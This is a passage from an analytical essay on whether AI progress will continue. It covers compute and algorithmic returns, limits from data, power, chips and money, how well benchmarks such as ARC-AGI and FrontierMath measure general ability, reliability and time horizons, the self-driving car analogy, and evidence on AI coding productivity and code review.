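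One reply is that loss is the wrong measure. As the rare-token example showed, a very small fall in average loss can accompany a large gain in reasoning. Returns look much better when measured by time horizon. If compute grows fivefold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon grows roughly as compute to the power 0.7. If it doubles every four months, the power is 1.3, so the horizon grows faster than compute. This calculation attributes all the growth to compute, although other things improved over the same years. Lewis would also point out that hours are no more a true scale of ability than loss is, but a customer who wants a two-day job done cares more about the horizon.

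The other reply is that algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold each year. If compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute would increase a millionfold in about five years, instead of between eight and nine. Progress on Ord's own example was faster still. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 90.5% by GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than the o3 preview a year before.

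Ord anticipated this argument. He says better algorithms make every point on the curve cheaper, but the next improvement still costs many times as much as the last, and computer scientists don't consider an exponentially slow method good just because someone made it three times faster. He is right about the shape of the curve. But a threefold saving every year compounds, so it can offset rising costs for as long as researchers keep finding new savings. Progress therefore depends on exponential growth in inputs or in efficiency, and neither can continue forever.

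### Data, power, chips and money

METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Infobae adds that METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during its work.

Human-written text is the only main input whose stock is more or less fixed. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion useful tokens, after adjusting for quality and for training on some text more than once. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. By 2025, Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. When compute grows fivefold a year and developers split the growth evenly between model size and data, the data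 must grow 2.2-fold a year, which turns 36 trillion tokens into 300 trillion in under three years.

If developers ran out of new human text, they could no longer make progress by feeding larger models proportionately more of it, but they could still use reinforcement learning, where models generate their own attempts, and train on video and on text written by other models. These substitutes work best where the results can be checked, so a shortage of human text would probably slow progress most in subjects without clear right answers.

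Power supply is harder to expand quickly than most inputs, since new plants and transmission lines take years to build. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year while chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, the power required will grow about 3.6-fold a year. Starting from Colossus 2's capacity, it would reach 43 gigawatts in three years, around a tenth of average electricity use in the United States. Developers can reduce the peak by training for longer or by spreading a run over several sites, but they cannot sustain that growth for long.

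Chips and money are closely linked because most of the money buys chips. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, 77% more than in 2025. Fortune reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, to $96 billion, so chip supply was still growing fast. But if the four companies' investment kept growing at 77% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, or about 6% of the world's output. Investors might pay for part of that growth if AI earned enough, but they could not pay for many more years of it.

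Spending growth of 77% a year is also too slow to sustain fivefold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, the total compute purchased grows about 2.5-fold a year. Developers can make up the difference by devoting a larger share of their chips to one run, but once that run uses most of their chips, the largest runs can grow only about as fast as the total.

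Limits on power, chips and money would therefore slow the trend before they stopped it. If horizons depended on compute alone, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year would lengthen their doubling time from four months to seven, the rate METR first reported in 2025. Better algorithms could make up some of the loss, though researchers also need compute to test new ones. Growth would nearly stop only if investment stopped growing, for instance because AI products failed to earn back their cost, or if governments or the companies chose to hold it back.

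## Whether higher scores mean more general ability

Even if developers find enough power, chips and money to keep scores rising for years, general ability could lag far behind. A high score is evidence of an ability only if a system without that ability would probably fail the test, and test designers have often misjudged whether such a system would fail.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

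In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test of whether models can follow an argument. Each question gave a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, only one of which made the reason support the claim. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 77% at best, three points below untrained people. But "not" and a few other common words appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Niven and Kao added a copy of each question with the claim negated and the right and wrong assumptions swapped. This made the words equally common in right and wrong answers, and BERT's best score fell to 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

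Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. Training favours any rule that lowers the loss, and counting how often a word appears is easier to learn than following an argument. Testing a model on questions kept out of training does not expose a shortcut if those questions have the same quirks as the training questions. A tester has to change the questions so that the shortcut fails but the real skill still works, as Niven and Kao did.

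### Puzzles meant to defeat preparation

François Chollet, who sees intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 so that preparation would not help. In the format described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), each task shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making every object fall to the bottom. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes no language or specialist knowledge, and every task is different. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

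Making models larger did little on its own to raise scores. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score by any method was still about 34%. Scores rose once systems began adapting to each task as they worked on it, by writing out long chains of reasoning or adjusting their weights on the task's examples. The best competition entry of 2024 scored 55.5%, and the o3 preview reached 88% that December.

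However, a cruder method could solve many of the tasks. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of simple rules until one fitted the examples. Together, that year's entries solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly with variations on this technique. About half the test may therefore have measured computing power more than reasoning.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several interacting rules in each task to make this kind of search harder. The ARC Prize Foundation tested 407 people and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. The public version of o3 scored 53% on the first test and 3% on the second. ARC Prize reported that by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro had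 reached 54%.

In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen and Austria's Fields Model Initiative won the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize with a score of 91.25%. Their system used open-source models and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, in which the foundation replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

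Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means at least two testers solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

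One reason for this low figure is the scoring rule, which rewards finishing in few actions:

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the system needed)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

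Squaring also makes progress look more sudden. A system that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people would score 7.8%, and one that needed 1.26 times as many would score 63%. The second system would score eight times as high as the first while being less than three times as efficient.

| Version | Time a person needs | Best early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 30 seconds a task | 20% (2020) | 90.5% (December 2025) |
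| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | about 3 minutes a task | 3% (May 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | about 8 minutes a game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The scores in the table come from different private sets and kinds of system, so small differences between them mean little.

### One model, two scores

Both later ARC-AGI-3 scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The foundation tested the model with two harnesses and published both results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. After each move, the model loses its private reasoning and keeps only the notes it wrote down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory. It preserves the private reasoning between moves and replaces the record of the game with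 a summary when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better with reasoning switched off and its memory managed by the adapter than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, probably because the model didn't have to work out the game again at every move.

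OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games. On the easier public games, the same two memory features raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI also objected that the official harness at the time discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol mixed results from the standard harness and the adapter. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. The adapter is better for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking. The foundation replies that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

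The adapter supplies memory but no advice about the games. A harness can also contain a person's solution. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1% on one of the other games but stayed at zero on another. Much of the cleverness in such a result comes from the people who wrote the harness, which is why the foundation keeps specially designed harnesses off its official leaderboard.

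The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Before launch, it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the adapter, Astra instead used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the foundation does not claim that success in such closed worlds amounts to AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop, quoted by TNW, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

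### Did the ability arrive, or was the test too easy?

AI systems took about five years to pass ARC-AGI-1, about one year to pass ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to pass ARC-AGI-3. They may now have the ability these tests were meant to measure, or it may be possible to pass the tests without it. A quick pass makes both explanations more plausible, because it suggests either that ability rose quickly or that the test was easier than its designers thought.

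The best evidence for real ability is how Astra played, which looks very much like learning a game. The private games use largely different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the public games would not have helped much. Astra kept notes on where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do in what order, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In a separate trial, where it could also write and run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

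The foundation has supplied the best evidence for the other explanation. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could prepare for such a test without seeing its private tasks. A model invents similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the correct ones. After millions of repetitions, hardly any private puzzle is truly new to the model. The authors believe that something like this happened with the first two tests, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the codes ARC uses for those colours, though nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. It had evidently trained on ARC data, but this does not show how much the training helped.

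Systems with little apparent general ability have also done well. The Fields Model Initiative's system, built for the competition, outscored the average human tester on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The work is self-published and the score is low, but it is more than four times what o3 scored on the private puzzles in 2025.

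The most informative result would be a model's score on a new kind of test before its developer has had a chance to prepare. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, then 0.4% on the new ARC-AGI-3 in March. A model with a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules should have kept more of its score. However, the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a low first score is partly due to how it chooses tasks. OpenAI showed that the harness also held models back. A fairer test would use new tasks that nobody had chosen for their difficulty to AI, and would let models keep their memories.

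A general improvement should also raise scores on other tests. When Astra was released, it scored 61 on a broad index of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol, according to Live Science, although it had scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3. It had improved in some areas, such as making fewer things up, but had got worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra therefore did not improve as much overall as it did on ARC-AGI-3. But an average can hide a real gain in one ability, and the index gave little weight to learning unfamiliar games.

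### Questions from experts

Scores have also risen quickly on two other tests that were meant to stay difficult. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. It contained about 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, chosen after leading models had failed them. At first, the best models answered fewer than one in ten correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026.

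The scores behind that figure differ greatly by type of question. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on questions that mainly require reasoning, but only 58% and 50% on those that mainly require knowledge. This fits Raschka's account, in which a model has to get its knowledge from pre-training and later training helps the model use it.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best models solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% on a corrected version.

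Leaked answers probably don't explain the progress. OpenAI, which paid for the test, could see 28 of the original problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back another 20. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten of the 20 hidden problems but only five of the 28 that OpenAI could see. These results are good evidence of mathematical ability but much weaker evidence of general ability, because mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to train on.

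### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

A benchmark score alone cannot show why a model succeeds or fails, so some researchers build tasks in which they can vary one thing at a time. The best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, uses four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and ten take 1,023.

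The team compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on, with ordinary versions that answered directly. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed completely on the hardest ones. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of failure, though they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, which suggested that familiarity mattered more than length.

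Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote partly as a joke with the help of Claude. He pointed out that the team had marked models wrong for not listing every move, even when the full list exceeded the output limit. At ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 discs takes about 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The team had also marked models wrong for not solving some of the larger river-crossing puzzles, which had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote a correct one.

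His objection about impossible puzzles is decisive. His objection about length is only partly right, because listing the moves for ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, and Claude was already failing there. Careless mistakes could account for much of this, because errors compound as in LeCun's formula. A model that gets one move in 200 wrong completes five discs 86% of the time, eight discs 28% of the time, and ten discs less than 1% of the time. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause an abrupt collapse without any change in how well the model understands the puzzle. Carelessness does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, though some may have written less to avoid listing so many moves.

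Later work has superseded the most dramatic conclusions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river-crossing experiment using only solvable puzzles, and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs of travellers. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they worked in short stages. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) reported completing a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by having separate runs of a small language model vote on each move. People designed the method of splitting up the task, so this result, too, reflects the harness as well as the model. But it shows that length alone does not prevent such a system from completing a solution.

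### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well has learned why its predictions are right. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, since the force depends only on the masses of the planet and star and the distance between them.

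The model predicted forces poorly. When the team searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different, meaningless one for each sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned rules of thumb for particular cases instead of one general law. Leading language models of the time, including o3, did no better at inferring the law from orbits and a few known forces, although they could certainly have stated it from memory.

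This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the deepest explanation, but the task did not require that explanation. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in 1609, nearly 80 years before Isaac Newton explained them. A model that fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict the next one without representing force. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues found that small changes to the training could determine which description a transformer learned. A transformer given a long stretch of an orbit fitted the curve, while one given only the last few positions developed an internal representation of the force. Vafa's result is therefore better evidence about one way of training a transformer than about transformers in general.

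### Old questions altered and new ones written

Altering familiar questions is a more direct way to look for shortcuts in large commercial models. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". Anyone who knew the medicine could still work out the answer, but a model that had only learned which answer usually goes with which symptoms would be misled. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points for Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model, but by only 9 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning seems to have reduced the reliance on shortcuts without removing it. The models in the study are now well out of date, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

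Scores on new questions are harder to dismiss, because a model cannot have memorised the answers. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues had several models attempt the American mathematical olympiad within hours of the contest and asked human experts to mark the proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model less than 5%, although some of them did very well on contests that required only a final number. This looked like strong evidence that the models could find answers but not reason properly. Newer methods overcame this weakness within a year. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 98% on the 2026 olympiad, which took place only weeks before the model was announced.

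Results in physics are similar. Artificial Analysis removed 30 questions from its private set of research-level physics problems that seven leading models had answered correctly in all five attempts. Astra still scored 72% on the remaining 40. Memorised answers cannot explain results like these, though training on many problems of the same type might. A new olympiad problem is unfamiliar in a much narrower sense than a new kind of work.

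### Very good at some things

Current models' strengths are also uneven. In the October 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, six models each had the top score on at least one of the nine tests. Astra led on the physics questions but trailed on obscure knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 58, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

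Changing the tests can substantially change how models compare. For the October version, the firm moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) widened from three points to 12, though the latter's developer had not yet released its weights. Tuning by some developers to the public tests would produce this result. But the new tests were also harder and covered different work, so tuning may not be the whole explanation.

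Despite this unevenness, models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found that a single factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their scores. People's scores follow the same pattern, but in models the factor may largely reflect the resources used to train them. A developer with more computing power can train a larger model on more data of every kind, which would raise scores on all 12 tests even if the skills behind them were unrelated. A high score would then help predict performance only on similar tests.

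## Whether gains carry over to real work and to AI research

An employer who automates a job needs the machine to succeed almost every time, or at least needs to know when it has failed. METR's best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task at which a model fails half the time. Few customers would accept that failure rate in bookkeeping or bus driving, so longer horizons show progress in useful work only if reliability also rises.

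### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any one ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰). A worker who gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%, and a worker needs 99.99% per step to finish 99%. The 99% and 99.9% workers would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

Like LeCun's formula for long answers, this calculation assumes that nobody can repair a mistake. If the worker who gets 99% of steps right catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and she finishes 90% of her jobs, the same share as if she had made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none.

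Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's data. He supposed that a model has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. In that case

chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why a model that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to produce two days' work.

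The formula also gives horizons for stricter standards. The table shows how much later a model would reach a given task length at each stricter standard than at 50%, if horizons keep doubling every seven months or every four months.

| Required success rate | Horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay, doubling every 7 months | Delay, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
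| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

Beyond 99% reliability, each additional "nine" (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. Each one therefore delays reaching a given horizon by about 23 months at the slower pace, or about 13 at the faster one.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's formula predicts three times. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had then published, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93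 minutes. Older models had also reached about 27 minutes, so Opus 4.5 had improved mainly on long tasks, which it still often failed.

The size of this gap is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the longer figure. The fitted curve also exaggerates the gap. METR (2026) explains in a modelling note that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can only fit those failures by sloping more gently, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. To measure the effect, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. This cut the ratio between the horizons from about ten to about four. Errors in the human timings probably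 lower the 80% figures a little further.

So the true gap is probably smaller than the published horizons suggest. But the failures on easy tasks were real, and they matter to customers who need reliable work.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord soon gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall over time. The risk fell during a task for every model, but it fell faster for people. On this reading, a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while a model goes on making mistakes. Newer models had a lower risk overall, but their risk did not fall faster than that of older models. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that an important gap remains between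 how people and models cope with longer tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot establish this. If half of a model's tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, the model succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. Its risk of failure seems to drop from 28% in the first hour to about 11% an hour after that, even though the risk within each task stays constant. The average falls only because the long tasks on which the model succeeds are nearly all easy ones.

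Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. If the risk of failure is constant throughout each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. Zhao estimated that for a typical leading model on METR's larger suite, both attempts succeed about as often as one attempt at a task only 1.4 times as long. Doubling a task's length therefore seems to more than double the risk, as it would if errors compound. The finding is fragile because it is no longer statistically clear when the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed people on. It might also mean that human working time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for a machine. None of Zhao's formal tests supported the idea that risk falls during a task.

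These disagreements hardly affect the 50% horizon, but they matter a great deal for work that must be dependable. Claude Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about four minutes if its failure rate were constant, but about seven seconds on the curve METR uses, drawn through the two published horizons. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which is a reasonable guess about growth but does not show how reliable any present model is.

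### Self-driving cars

Driving shows how long the last part of a task can take. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986. In 1995, a later Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, rode around Palo Alto in an early version of Waymo's car. The ride was faultless, and he thought the technology was very close.

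Developers thought so too. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Tesla did not launch its service, in Austin, until June 2025, and it used safety drivers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

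By late 2026 driverless taxis were an ordinary business in some cities. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*), and it operated in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Tesla's robotaxis had driven 10 million miles, less than a twentieth of Waymo's total, and some of those miles may have been supervised (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). But Tesla is expanding fast. In November it had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,321 (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*), though not all of them were necessarily carrying passengers.

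Karpathy describes the years between a demonstration and a finished product as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and he says that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three in his five years there. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, but it matches Ord's formula, in which steady exponential progress also adds one nine at regular intervals. It explains how experts can watch an excellent demonstration and misjudge the product's arrival by a decade. If the first nine took two years and the product needs five nines, eight years of work remain after a demonstration that makes it look nearly finished. Bar-Hillel had earlier given a harsher warning about the last 20% of machine translation.

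How many nines a product needs depends on what counts as a failure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses the state regulator's figures for July to September 2026. Waymo's cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however minor, so they drove 99.9994% of their miles without one, which is five nines. Remote staff had to help a car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, so the cars drove about 99.5% of their miles without help, which is two nines. The average passenger trip was 4.25 miles, so if cars need help as often with a passenger as without, roughly one trip in 50 involved a remote helper.

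Waymo could open its service long before its cars were reliable enough to handle everything alone, because people help them remotely. This works because a car can usually stop and wait for help. Waymo has to pay for that help and for the 48% of miles its cars drove without a passenger. Even with remote help, it had to take its cars off freeways for more than two months in mid-2026.

Language models may make the same progress faster than self-driving cars have. Copying a program costs far less than building a car, and a person can check a draft before it does any harm. The developers of self-driving cars also had to build basic perception almost from scratch, while language models already have broad knowledge they can apply to each new job. Karpathy accepts that software spreads much faster than cars, but he doubts that language models generalize as well as this argument requires. He also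 points out that a mistake in important software can expose the personal data of millions of people. How fast language models progress depends largely on whether they can detect when they need help, as the cars usually can.

### Freelance projects and experienced programmers

METR's tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult. The people it times do not know the project beforehand, so METR compares an eight-hour horizon with the work of a new hire or freelancer, not a longtime employee. The tasks also have clear criteria for success. In METR's original experiments, models did worse in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they had not been given.

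*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and product designs. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 did so on 1.7%.

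METR's curve for GPT-5 implies a success rate of about 14% on software tasks of that length. Some of the difference comes from the many projects that needed visual design, at which GPT-5 was weak, and some from having a client judge the whole product. The scores date from October 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so the scores are better evidence of the gap between tests and freelance work than of what AI can do now. But a year later, the leading models still fell short in Epoch's trial on its staff's work.

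Most people use AI as an assistant, and an assistant can be good without being able to finish the job alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomized trial of this kind of use. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task. The tools were mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

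The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour at the time, so a model that succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a newcomer an hour could still slow down an expert. With only 16 participants, the trial is weak evidence about programmers in general, and the tools are now old. The most durable result is that people badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work, because many claims about AI's usefulness rest on such judgments.

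METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and, in February 2026, estimated that AI saved time instead of adding to it. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. By then many participants did not want to work without AI, and some held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand, which probably hid part of the benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, notes that METR itself called the results "very weak evidence". Programmers who refuse to give up a tool probably find it useful, but the first trial gives reason to doubt their estimates of how much time it saves.

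### More code than anyone can review

Companies have now used AI coding tools long enough to show how faster coding affects the rest of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that was pushing to double its output. The number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the product, rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to check.

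The company coped by having people check less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no person reviewed was about nine times as high as before. The company accepted AI-written changes as often as others, even though they were larger, but acceptance is a weak sign of quality when the company has started to approve some changes automatically. When people reviewed AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments, and the changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

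*Vibe Coding* also cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. By May 2026 its data covered 22,000 developers, whose individual gains had lasted. But review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Because the figures come from a vendor, they should be treated with some caution, but they agree with what He and colleagues saw inside one company.

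The gains shrink further between writing code and getting software to users. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A team that produces 2.8 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases is either putting more than twice as much code into each release or leaving much of its code unreleased. Some of the extra code may go into improvements that do not count as releases, and some products may take longer to appear. Downloads also tend to understate gains in programmers' productivity, because people have only so much use for new apps.

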